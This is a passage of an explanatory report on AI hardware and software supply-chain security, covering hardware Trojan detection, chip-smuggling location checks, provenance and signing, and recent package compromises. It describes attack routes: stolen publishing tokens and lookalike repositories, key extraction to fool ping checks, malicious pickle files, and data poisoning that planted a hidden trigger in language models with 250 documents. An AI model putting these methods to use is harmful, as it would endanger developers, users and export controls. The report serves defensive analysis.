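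The method found 37 of the 40 differences. The three it missed were all on the newest chip, made with 28-nanometre technology. It also flagged 517 cells that nobody had changed, 360 of them on that chip. Imaging took 23 to 53 hours per chip, for areas of only about one to two square millimetres. At the newest chip's imaging speed, one microscope would need about 2.6 years for a 608-square-millimetre GPU, and current accelerators have much smaller features. Using more microscopes or examining only the most sensitive areas would reduce the time needed.

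The comparison also requires a design file, which accelerator makers do not normally give customers. Puschner and colleagues assume the original design is trustworthy, so they look for changes made during manufacture or transport.

### How many units to open

Because a buyer cannot destroy every chip, it has to rely on a sample. If a share *p* of a large supply is altered and the buyer examines *n* units chosen at random, the chance of missing all the altered ones is:

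(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of units are altered, the chance that 299 sampled units are all clean is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. The buyer therefore needs to examine 299 units for 95% confidence of finding at least one altered unit, or about 2,995 if only 0.1% are altered. At $30,000 per accelerator, destroying even 299 would cost about $9 million.

The formula assumes that the supply is much larger than the sample. For an order of 10,000 accelerators with ten altered, opening about 2,590 would be enough, but that is still about a quarter of the order. If only one is altered, the buyer has to open 9,500. Sampling therefore works against a counterfeiter who fakes many units, but not against a state that alters a few for one customer.

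These figures also assume that the inspection recognises every altered unit it examines. If it catches only one in three, the buyer must inspect about 900 units instead of 299 when 1% are altered. The buyer must also choose the sample, since a dishonest supplier would offer clean units. The practical approach is to check certificates on every server, X-ray some of the boards and destroy very few chips.

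### The disputed Supermicro story

In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives had placed tiny spy chips on Supermicro server boards during manufacture. It cited 17 anonymous sources and said the attack had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC said they had no reason to doubt the denials. A firm hired by Supermicro tested a sample of boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a further article in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

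Seventeen sources are a good reason to investigate, but outsiders cannot question them or tell whether several were repeating the same account. Convincing proof would start with a board with a custody record going back to the factory. Investigators would compare the board with its design and with other boards from the same batch, open the extra chip to find out what it did, and let a second laboratory repeat the work.

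The evidence against the story also has limits. The companies had commercial reasons to deny it, and a clean sample cannot rule out a small, targeted operation. If 0.1% of boards had contained an implant, a random sample of 300 would have missed every one about 74% of the time. But the burden of proof is on the people making the claim, and it remains unproven because no one has produced a board with an implant in eight years. Buyers still have good reason to look for extra components, since such an attack is technically possible.

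### Looking for Trojans before fabrication

Designers can search for hidden circuits before the foundry makes the chip, while they can still read the whole design and correct it cheaply. Simulation runs the design on chosen inputs, so it can miss a rare trigger just as an electrical test can. Formal verification proves mathematically that a statement holds for every possible input, including rare triggers. For example, it can prove that no ordinary program can change a certain security setting. However, it covers only the statements that engineers thought to write down.

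AI can help with both methods. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine one module of an open-source NVIDIA accelerator. The models identified what needed protection, proposed a threat and wrote tests for it. In simulation, the module accepted all 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission, and 30 of them reached other parts of the accelerator.

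The flaw was a missing access check rather than a planted Trojan, and it would be dangerous only if an untrusted program could reach the module in a finished chip. The result is still useful because a saboteur could leave out a check as easily as add a circuit. Hasan and colleagues say engineers must confirm the models' suggestions with simulation and formal proof.

Other researchers have trained neural networks to detect Trojans in circuit designs. But *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) also cites research on backdoors in these detectors, so an attacker might corrupt both the design and the tool that checks it.

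Someone at the foundry can alter a clean design. Designers try to leave little room in the layout for extra circuits, but it is difficult to eliminate that room completely. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams with 23 chip designers tried to protect 7-nanometre chip layouts against three specialists who tried to insert Trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts had some exploitable weaknesses.

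A manufacturer certifies whatever comes off its production line, so a certificate does not show whether anyone has tampered with the chip's circuitry. If an engineer hides a circuit in the design, or the foundry adds one to every chip, each chip still receives a genuine key and a valid certificate. It also passes attestation, which checks firmware and settings rather than transistors. A certificate can rule out a chip made by someone else, but the buyer still has to trust the manufacturer and its suppliers.

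To better justify that trust, the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for screening of developers, lists of approved manufacturers, security requirements that also bind subcontractors, and several suppliers where feasible. Comparing results from different makers' accelerators could also expose a Trojan that changes those results, but not one that only leaks data.

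## Checking where exported chips are

An accelerator's built-in key can prove that the chip is genuine, but not where it is. Location matters to the US government, which has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these controls, can learn from sales documents where a chip is supposed to go, but finding out where it is a year later usually takes a tip-off or a visit.

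Several research groups and members of Congress want exported chips to prove their location. The method they discuss most often is to measure how quickly a chip responds to a signal.

### The evidence of smuggling

US indictments and investigative journalism have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* puts the sales in one alleged scheme at $2.5 billion. Some of these cases are still only accusations.

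A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be illegally diverted at any of these points. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The article also cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips had reached China in three months. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips also reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

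*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also combined Chinese government records with corporate and Southeast Asian trade data, and identified three pathways by which restricted NVIDIA chips "likely" reach Chinese users, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. The caution is appropriate because trade records show what someone declared at a border, but seldom who ended up using the chips.

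The total is much less certain. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. At $30,000 each, they would have cost about $13.5 billion. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory location checks, cites an estimate of 140,000 for 2024 alone. The two estimates are consistent only if smuggling more than doubled in 2025, or if the researchers counted chips differently.

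All such estimates depend on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. Suppose the known schemes moved 50,000 chips. The total would be 100,000 if half of all smuggling goes undetected, and 500,000 if 90% does.

NVIDIA no longer disputes that smuggling happens. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In his prepared statement, he said NVIDIA had not knowingly sold to any company that diverted its chips (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

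BIS looks for diverted chips using trade data, intelligence, industry tips and visits to foreign buyers. Avellar (2026) says in the IAPS guide *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the agency's small budget and outdated technology hold this work back. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These trackers can follow a crate, but they are of little use once someone unpacks the server and throws the packaging away.

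### How timing limits distance

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It needs a "landmark", a trusted server whose position the verifier knows, and it works much like the attestation exchange between the hospital and its rented server:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its built-in key and sends back the signature.
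3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature.
4. The verifier converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The signal has to travel there and back, so the conversion is:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply after 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 6 / 2 = 600 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be in Shenzhen.

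A radio signal travels faster through air, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A cautious verifier who used that speed would get a limit of 900 kilometres, which still excludes Shenzhen.

The result only places the chip somewhere inside a circle on the map. A circle with a 600-kilometre radius around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Indonesia. A second landmark in Kuala Lumpur could narrow this down. If it gets a reply in 1 millisecond, the chip is within 100 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur and must be in Malaysia.

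Real replies take longer than the formula's minimum because cables rarely run straight, routers hold traffic briefly, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond widens the circle by 100 kilometres. The verifier can reduce the effect of congestion, which only ever adds delay, by sending many pings and keeping the fastest reply. A technical design note also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives a median error of under 100 kilometres. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but checking a data centre in Hanoi, less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, would require a nearby landmark.

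A smuggler cannot use delay to make a chip seem closer than it is, because a slower reply only widens the circle in which the chip could be. If the chip in Singapore waited before replying, so that the round trip took 30 milliseconds, the circle's radius would grow to 3,000 kilometres and Shenzhen would fall inside it. The owner would only have raised suspicion about a chip that had not been smuggled. To pass for one in Singapore, a chip in Shenzhen would have to reply in less than 26 milliseconds, which is physically impossible.

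The same reasoning answers part of an objection from the government-relations strategist Hoefer (2025), who writes in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that smugglers can easily route pings through proxy networks. A proxy in Singapore can fool a website that looks up where an internet address is registered, but it can't sign the random number. It has to pass the number to the chip in Shenzhen and wait for the answer, which adds time.

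### Stolen keys and silent chips

The proxy would work if it held the chip's key. A smuggler who had extracted the key could put it on an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would sign each number and reply within a few milliseconds while the accelerator trained models in Shenzhen. The timing would reflect the computer's location instead of the accelerator's.

A smuggler can take as long as needed to extract a chip's key and may be willing to damage a few chips in the process. But every H100 has its own key, so someone hiding 10,000 of them would need to extract 10,000 keys. If each extraction takes days in a laboratory, location checks still detect large shipments. A flaw that let software read the keys would immediately remove that protection.

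Because of this risk, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying a GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware, which is harder for a thief to copy to another machine than a number. The prototype recognised GPUs it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. A working system would have to recognise one chip among millions, after years of wear.

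A simpler way to defeat a ping is not to answer it. A cluster can train a model without an internet connection, and nobody can measure the distance to a chip that never receives a challenge. Chips that are where they should be also go silent, because they break down, sit in storage or run on networks that their owners have isolated for security. If 1% of a million exported chips were silent on a given day, BIS would have 10,000 to account for. Many chips disappear during shipping and warehousing, before anyone has switched them on, and Avellar notes that timing gives limited visibility at that stage.

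Location verification therefore depends on requiring owners to account for chips that do not report their location. Otherwise, it would mostly confirm the locations of chips that nobody had smuggled. In June 2025 CNAS recommended software that would let owners prove that their chips are not in China. Under this approach, an owner whose chips could not produce a recent proof would have to explain why, perhaps to an inspector.

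### CSET's comparison of methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, assesses the main alternatives on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Only two methods met all four criteria.

| Method | How it locates a chip | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Someone visits the data centre | Yes |
| Ping timing | Signal delay limits the distance | Yes |
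| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends in chips for checking | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory software | A management tool lists the owner's equipment | No |
| GPS | The chip uses satellite signals | No |
| Network topology | The chip's network connections suggest a region | No |

All the rejected methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. GPS signals, for example, are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, according to Transformer, and are easy to fake. IAPS is more accepting of video. Avellar acknowledges that an owner could stage an inspection or generate the footage with AI, but still lists video as a cheaper option than a visit. The disagreement is mostly about how much a single check has to prove. A video call can help an inspector decide whether to travel, even if it would be weak evidence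 on its own.

Feldgoise and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Pings also scale better, because a landmark can ping another thousand chips at little extra cost, while an inspector has to visit them in person. A result that holds across so many scenarios does not depend on a single favorable assumption, though it still depends on how well the model represents smugglers who adapt.

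CSET prefers a central ping system, with a small number of inspections to follow up suspicious results. One organisation would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it is somewhere else, even after several changes of owner. This organisation could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If each reseller were responsible only for its own sales, a chip could drop out of the records as soon as it reached a dishonest reseller.

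CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the landmarks and reporting servers, since a chip designer that polices its own customers has a conflict of interest. It also advises BIS to let companies choose and test their own methods at first. The agency could later require whichever worked best.

The endorsement is qualified. CSET expects location verification to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it also finds "significant shortcomings" that limit the system's net value and says they have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added expense could deter some smuggling, but that nobody can know how much. Leads are also useful only if someone follows them up, often in a country where American officials have no power to enter a building, and the agency that would receive them is already short of staff and money.

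### What it would cost

CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial", which is less optimistic than earlier work. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that a purely software-based timing system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Like CSET, IAPS preferred timing to GPS and wanted a central registry of chips.

Other IAPS figures are hard to reconcile with that total. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, so even the smallest network would exceed $1 million within five months. The difference may be that verifiers could rent landmarks instead of building them. A demonstration on NVIDIA's H100 used servers from Google's cloud.

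Either way, the landmarks cost little compared with the chips. The highest figure, $12.5 million a year, would buy about 420 accelerators at $30,000 each. The larger expenses are likely to be keeping the registry accurate, updating firmware on chips that are already abroad, and sending people to investigate. The IAPS estimate is best read as the cost of the basic mechanism, and is of little use for estimating what a government would pay to run an enforcement programme.

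### "Potentially infeasible"

The dispute over whether location checks are feasible began with the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 that would require them for exported AI chips. That July, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review first. In March 2026 the association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

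Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill and a former particle physicist who has designed chips, says NVIDIA staff told him otherwise. In November 2026 he told *MIT Technology Review* that the company's representatives had responded to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is one side's recollection of a private conversation, and he wants the bill to pass.

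Better evidence supports his conclusion. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the necessary technology was readily available and that NVIDIA's chips already contained much of it. The signing key is the hardest part to add afterwards, and recent data-centre GPUs already have one for attestation. If the rest can be done with a firmware update, IAPS thinks the work could take as little as six months, whereas a major change to a chip's design usually takes two or three years.

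NVIDIA has since started doing something similar. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool for monitoring GPUs across data centres. It expanded its export-compliance programme on 30 November 2026, and *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that "neoclouds" outside the United States will have to use the tool. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the system already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses signal delay and other server data to judge whether chips are where they should be.

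After that, it is hard to keep calling the basic idea infeasible. "Untested" is still partly fair, because the 100,000 GPUs belong to customers who agreed to install the software, so they are little evidence of how well the method works against an owner who is trying to cheat. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) points out that NVIDIA gave no starting date in its announcement and did not say in detail whether the rule covers equipment it has already sold. NVIDIA will also keep inspecting customers' sites. Under this arrangement it checks on its own customers, which is the conflict of interest that CSET wanted to avoid.

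### Back doors, privacy and foreign buyers

NVIDIA's public objections in 2025 were about trust. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips that summer, the company said the chips had no back doors, meaning hidden ways past the normal security checks. It argued that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025).

Supporters of location checks reply, correctly, that a ping needs no back door. The chip signs a number, as it does for any customer who requests attestation, and this doesn't let the landmark read the chip's memory or switch it off. But Foster also planned a bill in 2025 to stop unlicensed chips from starting, and he now says he will introduce legislation requiring a licence to operate advanced GPUs. If a chip needs outside permission to run, somebody can disable it by withholding that permission. Foreign buyers can reasonably fear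 that mandatory location checks will lead to mandatory licences.

On privacy, the CAIS Action Fund argues that a ping would confirm only a chip's approximate region and reveal nothing about the models or data on it. Operators already collect more detailed information from each GPU, including its temperature and power use. A customer might still mind that the location report would go to an American agency or its contractor, whereas temperature readings normally stay with the data centre's operator.

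Hoefer raises a more practical security concern, that any tracking system would itself become a target. A spy could use a central registry to find roughly where the world's most valuable computing equipment is, and the signing service on each chip would be more firmware that could contain a flaw. Designers can limit the firmware risk by making the service very small and giving it no access to the customer's work. The registry needs the same protection as any other sensitive government database, though attackers have breached such databases before.

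Critics of location checks expect buyers to turn to suppliers such as Huawei if American chips come with surveillance. IAPS and the CAIS Action Fund expect the checks to help sales, because the US government could approve exports to countries it now regards as risky instead of restricting them all. Neither side has much evidence yet, but the reaction of neoclouds in Malaysia and Singapore to NVIDIA's new requirement should provide some.

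Hoefer's best point is that a chip's location means little unless you know who is using the chip. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers working remotely on advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would pass every ping test because they are where their owners said they would be. Avellar therefore treats checking customers and checking what they do with the chips as separate tasks, which require company records and questions to the cloud provider.

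## Verified software, models and data

A genuine chip in a known location still runs whatever its operator loads onto it. AI companies write only part of that software and download much of the rest as packages (ready-made bundles of code) from public sites such as the Python Package Index (PyPI). Many also start from a model that someone else trained. To trust the result, they need provenance, a verifiable record of where each part came from and who changed it.

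### From source code to loading

Suppose a company builds the diagnostic model that the hospital ran on its rented server. The table follows the model from the first line of code until it starts running. It is based mainly on *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a risk catalogue from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group.

| Step | What an attacker could do | What to sign or record |
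|---|---|---|
| Source code | Hide a trigger in the code that defines the model's structure | A second engineer's review of each change |
| Data | Add or alter training examples | Each source's version, origin and hash, and every cleaning step |
| Training | Plant code in a software package, or alter a saved copy of the model | Exact package versions with hashes, and a signature on each saved copy |
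| Evaluation | Fake the results so that a bad model passes | The tests and their results, in a tamper-proof record |
| Packaging | Change the weights while converting them to another file format | Hashes of the files before and after |
| Release | Replace files on the download site | One signature covering all the model's files |
| Loading | Supply an altered model | A check of that signature before opening any file |

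Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, need signatures because training jobs often restart from them. An insider could alter the latest checkpoint and then force a restart. Training would continue from the altered weights, and every later checkpoint would inherit the change.

Hashing the data also doesn't cover how much of each source the training program uses. The catalogue gives an example mixture of 80% high-confidence sources, 15% trusted news and 5% forums. An insider who swapped the last two figures would triple the share of forum posts without changing any data files, so the company has to protect the mixture settings too.

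### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, usually with each component's version, supplier and hash. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software-security group OWASP.

Both formats now cover AI. CycloneDX can list a model as a component, with a "model card" that gives its architecture, task and training datasets. SPDX has separate fields for models and datasets, and the dataset fields include how the data were collected and whether they contain sensitive personal information.

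These lists are most useful when a package or dataset turns out to be compromised. When researchers announce that a package version is malicious, a company with a CycloneDX list can check whether it is affected in seconds instead of hours, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. A company that learns of a poisoned dataset could likewise look up which of its models were trained on it.

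Before such an announcement, the malicious version looks like any other entry. Another weakness is that the AI fields mostly contain what the developer chose to declare. A scanner can find an undeclared software package on a disk, but it cannot reliably detect an undeclared dataset from a model's weights.

### Build provenance and SLSA

A build system turns the source code that people review into the package that a company downloads. An attacker who interferes with the build can alter the package without changing the source code. Build provenance is a statement of which source code, build system and settings produced a particular file.

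SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), grades this evidence:

- **Level 1:** The package comes with provenance. This catches honest mistakes, such as a release from the wrong version of the code, but an attacker can easily forge it.
- **Level 2:** A hosted build service runs the build and signs the provenance. Anyone who alters the package afterwards leaves a mismatch.
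- **Level 3:** The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from the build's own scripts, so a malicious script cannot write false provenance for itself.

The levels rate how far to trust the record, not the quality of the code. A Level 3 build of malicious source code produces malicious software with accurate provenance. A separate set of levels covers how a project manages its source code, and the highest requires two people to agree to each change.

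Reproducible builds provide a check that does not require trusting the build service. If the same source code and tools always produce an identical file, an outsider can repeat the build and compare hashes. Developers first have to remove harmless differences caused by things like the time of the build or the order in which it reads files.

Repeating a process and comparing the results works for verifying software packages and conversions of a model between formats. It rarely works for training, because rounding differences can produce different weights even without tampering, and a second run costs as much as the first. For the weights, a buyer usually has to rely on signed records from the developer.

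### How attackers got into LiteLLM twice

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use more than 100 language models through one interface. Machines that run it often hold passwords and keys for many other services, which makes it a valuable target. Attackers published malicious versions in March and October 2026.

The March attack reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner used in its release pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes new versions. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the pipeline always installed the newest Trivy, without fixing a version or checking a hash. Attackers published a malicious Trivy, obtained LiteLLM's publishing token and uploaded two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials. LiteLLM's public source code remained clean, so a reproducible build from it would not have matched the uploaded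 packages. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* treats such a mismatch as a warning sign in itself.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads of the uploaded LiteLLM package. PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. Users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times in the period before quarantine, so nearly half of all installations fetched the newest version automatically.

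Luck helped a lot in detecting the malware quickly. According to Trend Micro, people noticed it because a bug kept starting new processes until their machines crashed. Without that bug, the malware could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Pinning Trivy to an exact version and hash would have kept the malicious scanner out of LiteLLM's pipeline. LiteLLM's users could have protected themselves with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) told customers that LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because it pinned its package versions.

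The Python Developer Tooling Handbook objects that hashes would not have caught this attack, because the malicious file was a genuine upload with a correct hash. That is true for anyone who updated their lock file during those two and a half hours, since the updated lock file would have recorded the malware's hash as correct. Anyone who kept their existing lock file would have stayed on the old version.

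PyPI therefore also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published in the last few days. Three days would have been more than enough in March. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the company exempts them, and it still relies on someone else finding the malware in the meantime.

A lock file needs hashes as well as version numbers. Until July 2026, an attacker with a stolen token could have added a new file to an old, trusted release. The package index now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a statement that Willison quotes.

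### A valid signature on a malicious release

LiteLLM tightened its pipeline after March by moving releases into a separate code repository, signing its Docker images, and adopting Trusted Publishing. Under Trusted Publishing, the package index gives an approved pipeline a short-lived credential for each upload, so LiteLLM no longer had a permanent publishing token for attackers to steal.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a configuration file that LiteLLM accidentally made public on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an experimental system for AI agents. Staff noticed the mistake and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

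On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the agent system. The system needed access to LiteLLM's code on GitHub only to propose changes, but its token had all the permissions of the organisation's owner. The attacker took that token and used it to collect two engineers' tokens.

On 21 October the attacker redirected the release pipeline to a lookalike repository whose address began "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI". A release normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but that week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could publish. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it.

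The company's own pipeline then, in LiteLLM's words, "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The index and the public container registries carried it, but customers on the private enterprise release were not affected. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that an outside researcher raised the alarm at 12:06 UTC, 26 minutes after publication. The index quarantined the package at 13:23, and the last Docker images were gone by 14:20.

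Cancelling the key in May, or using a token that could only propose changes, would have prevented all of this. The office device rule might not have, because Jensen and Wang acknowledge that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed it. Requiring two approvals works only if a different person controls each account.

Provenance might have exposed the lookalike repository, but only if it recorded the source code that the pipeline fetched. A record naming only the pipeline would have looked normal, because the pipeline was genuine. SLSA does not require a complete list of what a build downloads, even at Level 3. Users would also have needed a rule requiring the source's address to match the expected one exactly.

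In November, LiteLLM began signing releases without a stored key, so attackers have no stored key to steal. But the October pipeline would have signed the release with or without one. A one-day cooldown would have protected users without any of these checks.

### Stolen accounts and other packages

A simpler attack compromised PyTorch Lightning, a widely used package for training models, on 30 April 2026. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that attackers took over the publisher's account and uploaded two versions that gathered developers' credentials and published further infected packages. OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' advisory, which has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

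The right control depends on what the attackers stole. A physical login key stops someone who has only a password, while Trusted Publishing removes the permanent upload token. However, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, October 2026) describes a weakness in the version of Trusted Publishing used by npm, the main index for JavaScript packages.

A malicious package can harm people who install it but never use it. In November, attackers hijacked Microsoft's Agent Framework package (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). According to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, the malware ran every time Python started. Installing fewer packages therefore reduces the risk. When attackers compromised Mistral AI's package in May, LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts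 Mistral's service directly and had never installed the package.

### Signing a model file by file

A model is usually distributed as a folder containing weights, settings and the vocabulary used to split text into tokens. OpenSSF argues that these folders need signatures because the team that trains a model generally doesn't deploy it. Its method hashes every file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing does not change the model.

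Here is a small version. Each file is a single number, and the toy hash is the remainder after dividing by 31.

| File | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 120 | 27 |
| Vocabulary | 455 | 21 |
| Weights | 873 | 05 |

The list written as one number is 272105, and its own hash is 18. The publisher signs this hash with the private key from the earlier example, 7, by raising 18 to the seventh power and dividing by 33. The remainder, 6, is the signature. The hospital raises 6 to the third power, which gives 216, and divides by 33. The remainder is 18, which matches the list's hash, so the list is genuine. The hospital then hashes each file and compares the result with the list.

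If an intruder changes the weights from 873 to 874, the weights' hash becomes 06. The list still contains 05, so the hospital refuses to load the model. The mismatch also identifies the altered file. If the intruder also changes the list to 272106, the list's hash becomes 19, but the signature still gives 18, so the check fails one step earlier.

Signing the whole list is safer than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, an intruder could combine this year's weights with last year's vocabulary, and every signature would be valid even though the publisher never released that combination. The hospital should also reject any file missing from the list and load the same copy it checked.

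Sigstore's *model_signing* software signs SHA-256 hashes and can hash a very large file in sections. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the tool, shows that the person verifying a model has to state whose signature to expect. Otherwise, an attacker could sign an altered model under another name and it would pass verification. In its usual setup, the tool also records each signature in a public log.

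### Model files that run code

Checking a file's signature before opening it matters most for formats that can carry code. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them. These instructions can call other Python functions, so an attacker can take over a machine as soon as someone loads a malicious file.

The safetensors format stores model weights without executable instructions, so opening a file does not run code from it. A header lists the name, number type, dimensions and file position of each table of weights, and the rest of the file contains only numbers.

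The Coalition for Secure AI wants companies to ban pickle and lists JSON, ONNX and SavedModel among the alternatives. SavedModel is a questionable choice because it is the format of Google's TensorFlow, whose security policy tells users to treat models as programs, since a model can read and write files. Safetensors has limits too. A safetensors file may come in a folder with Python scripts, a flaw in the program that reads the file's header could still let an attacker in, and the format does not protect against harmful weights.

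PyTorch, the most common tool for building models, still reads pickle files, but since January 2025 it has by default allowed only a short list of instructions in them. In April 2025, researchers disclosed that a flaw in this restricted mode in earlier PyTorch versions let a crafted file run code.

By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site. It reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings in about 51,700 models, or just under 4% of the repositories. Most of the findings are probably not attacks, because scanners flag instructions that could do harm, and honest developers use some of them. Protect AI also sells the scanner, so it benefits from reporting a large number.

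Scanners also miss some malicious code. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face with malicious code that the site's scanner had not flagged, partly because the files used an unusual form of compression. Switching from pickle to a safer format would be more reliable, but has been slow. In *PickleBall* (2025), Andreas Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of popular models on the site still used pickle.

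### What a hash can show about data

Some of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses. The curator checks the images once, and each company that trains on them downloads its own copies later. The images may have changed by then. The Coalition for Secure AI calls such lists especially vulnerable.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 how cheaply someone could exploit this. The domain names of some websites on the lists had expired, so anyone could buy them and put new pictures at the old addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 40,000 images, or 0.01% of the 400 million listed in LAION-400M.

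If the curator publishes a hash of each image beside its address, a company can discard every image whose hash no longer matches. It will also lose many harmless images, because a website that shrinks a photograph or saves it in another format changes the hash. Storing a fixed copy of the whole dataset avoids this loss, but it takes a lot of space, and the curator may not have the right to distribute the images.

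C2PA is an industry group that writes standards for documenting the origin of media. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends a signed record containing the dataset's hash. For a dataset in several files, one top-level record can list them all. According to the guidance, the hash can verify that a poisoning attack has not modified the dataset, but this check detects only changes made after the hash was calculated. Data poisoned before then would still match the signed hash.

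A small amount of malicious training data may be enough to compromise a model. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents could create a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. For the largest model, those documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the result does not show that 250 documents could cause more dangerous behavior.

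Finding 250 documents by inspection in a collection of 100 million is hard because they make up only one in 400,000. A reviewer who read 100,000 documents chosen at random would have about a 78% chance of missing all 250.

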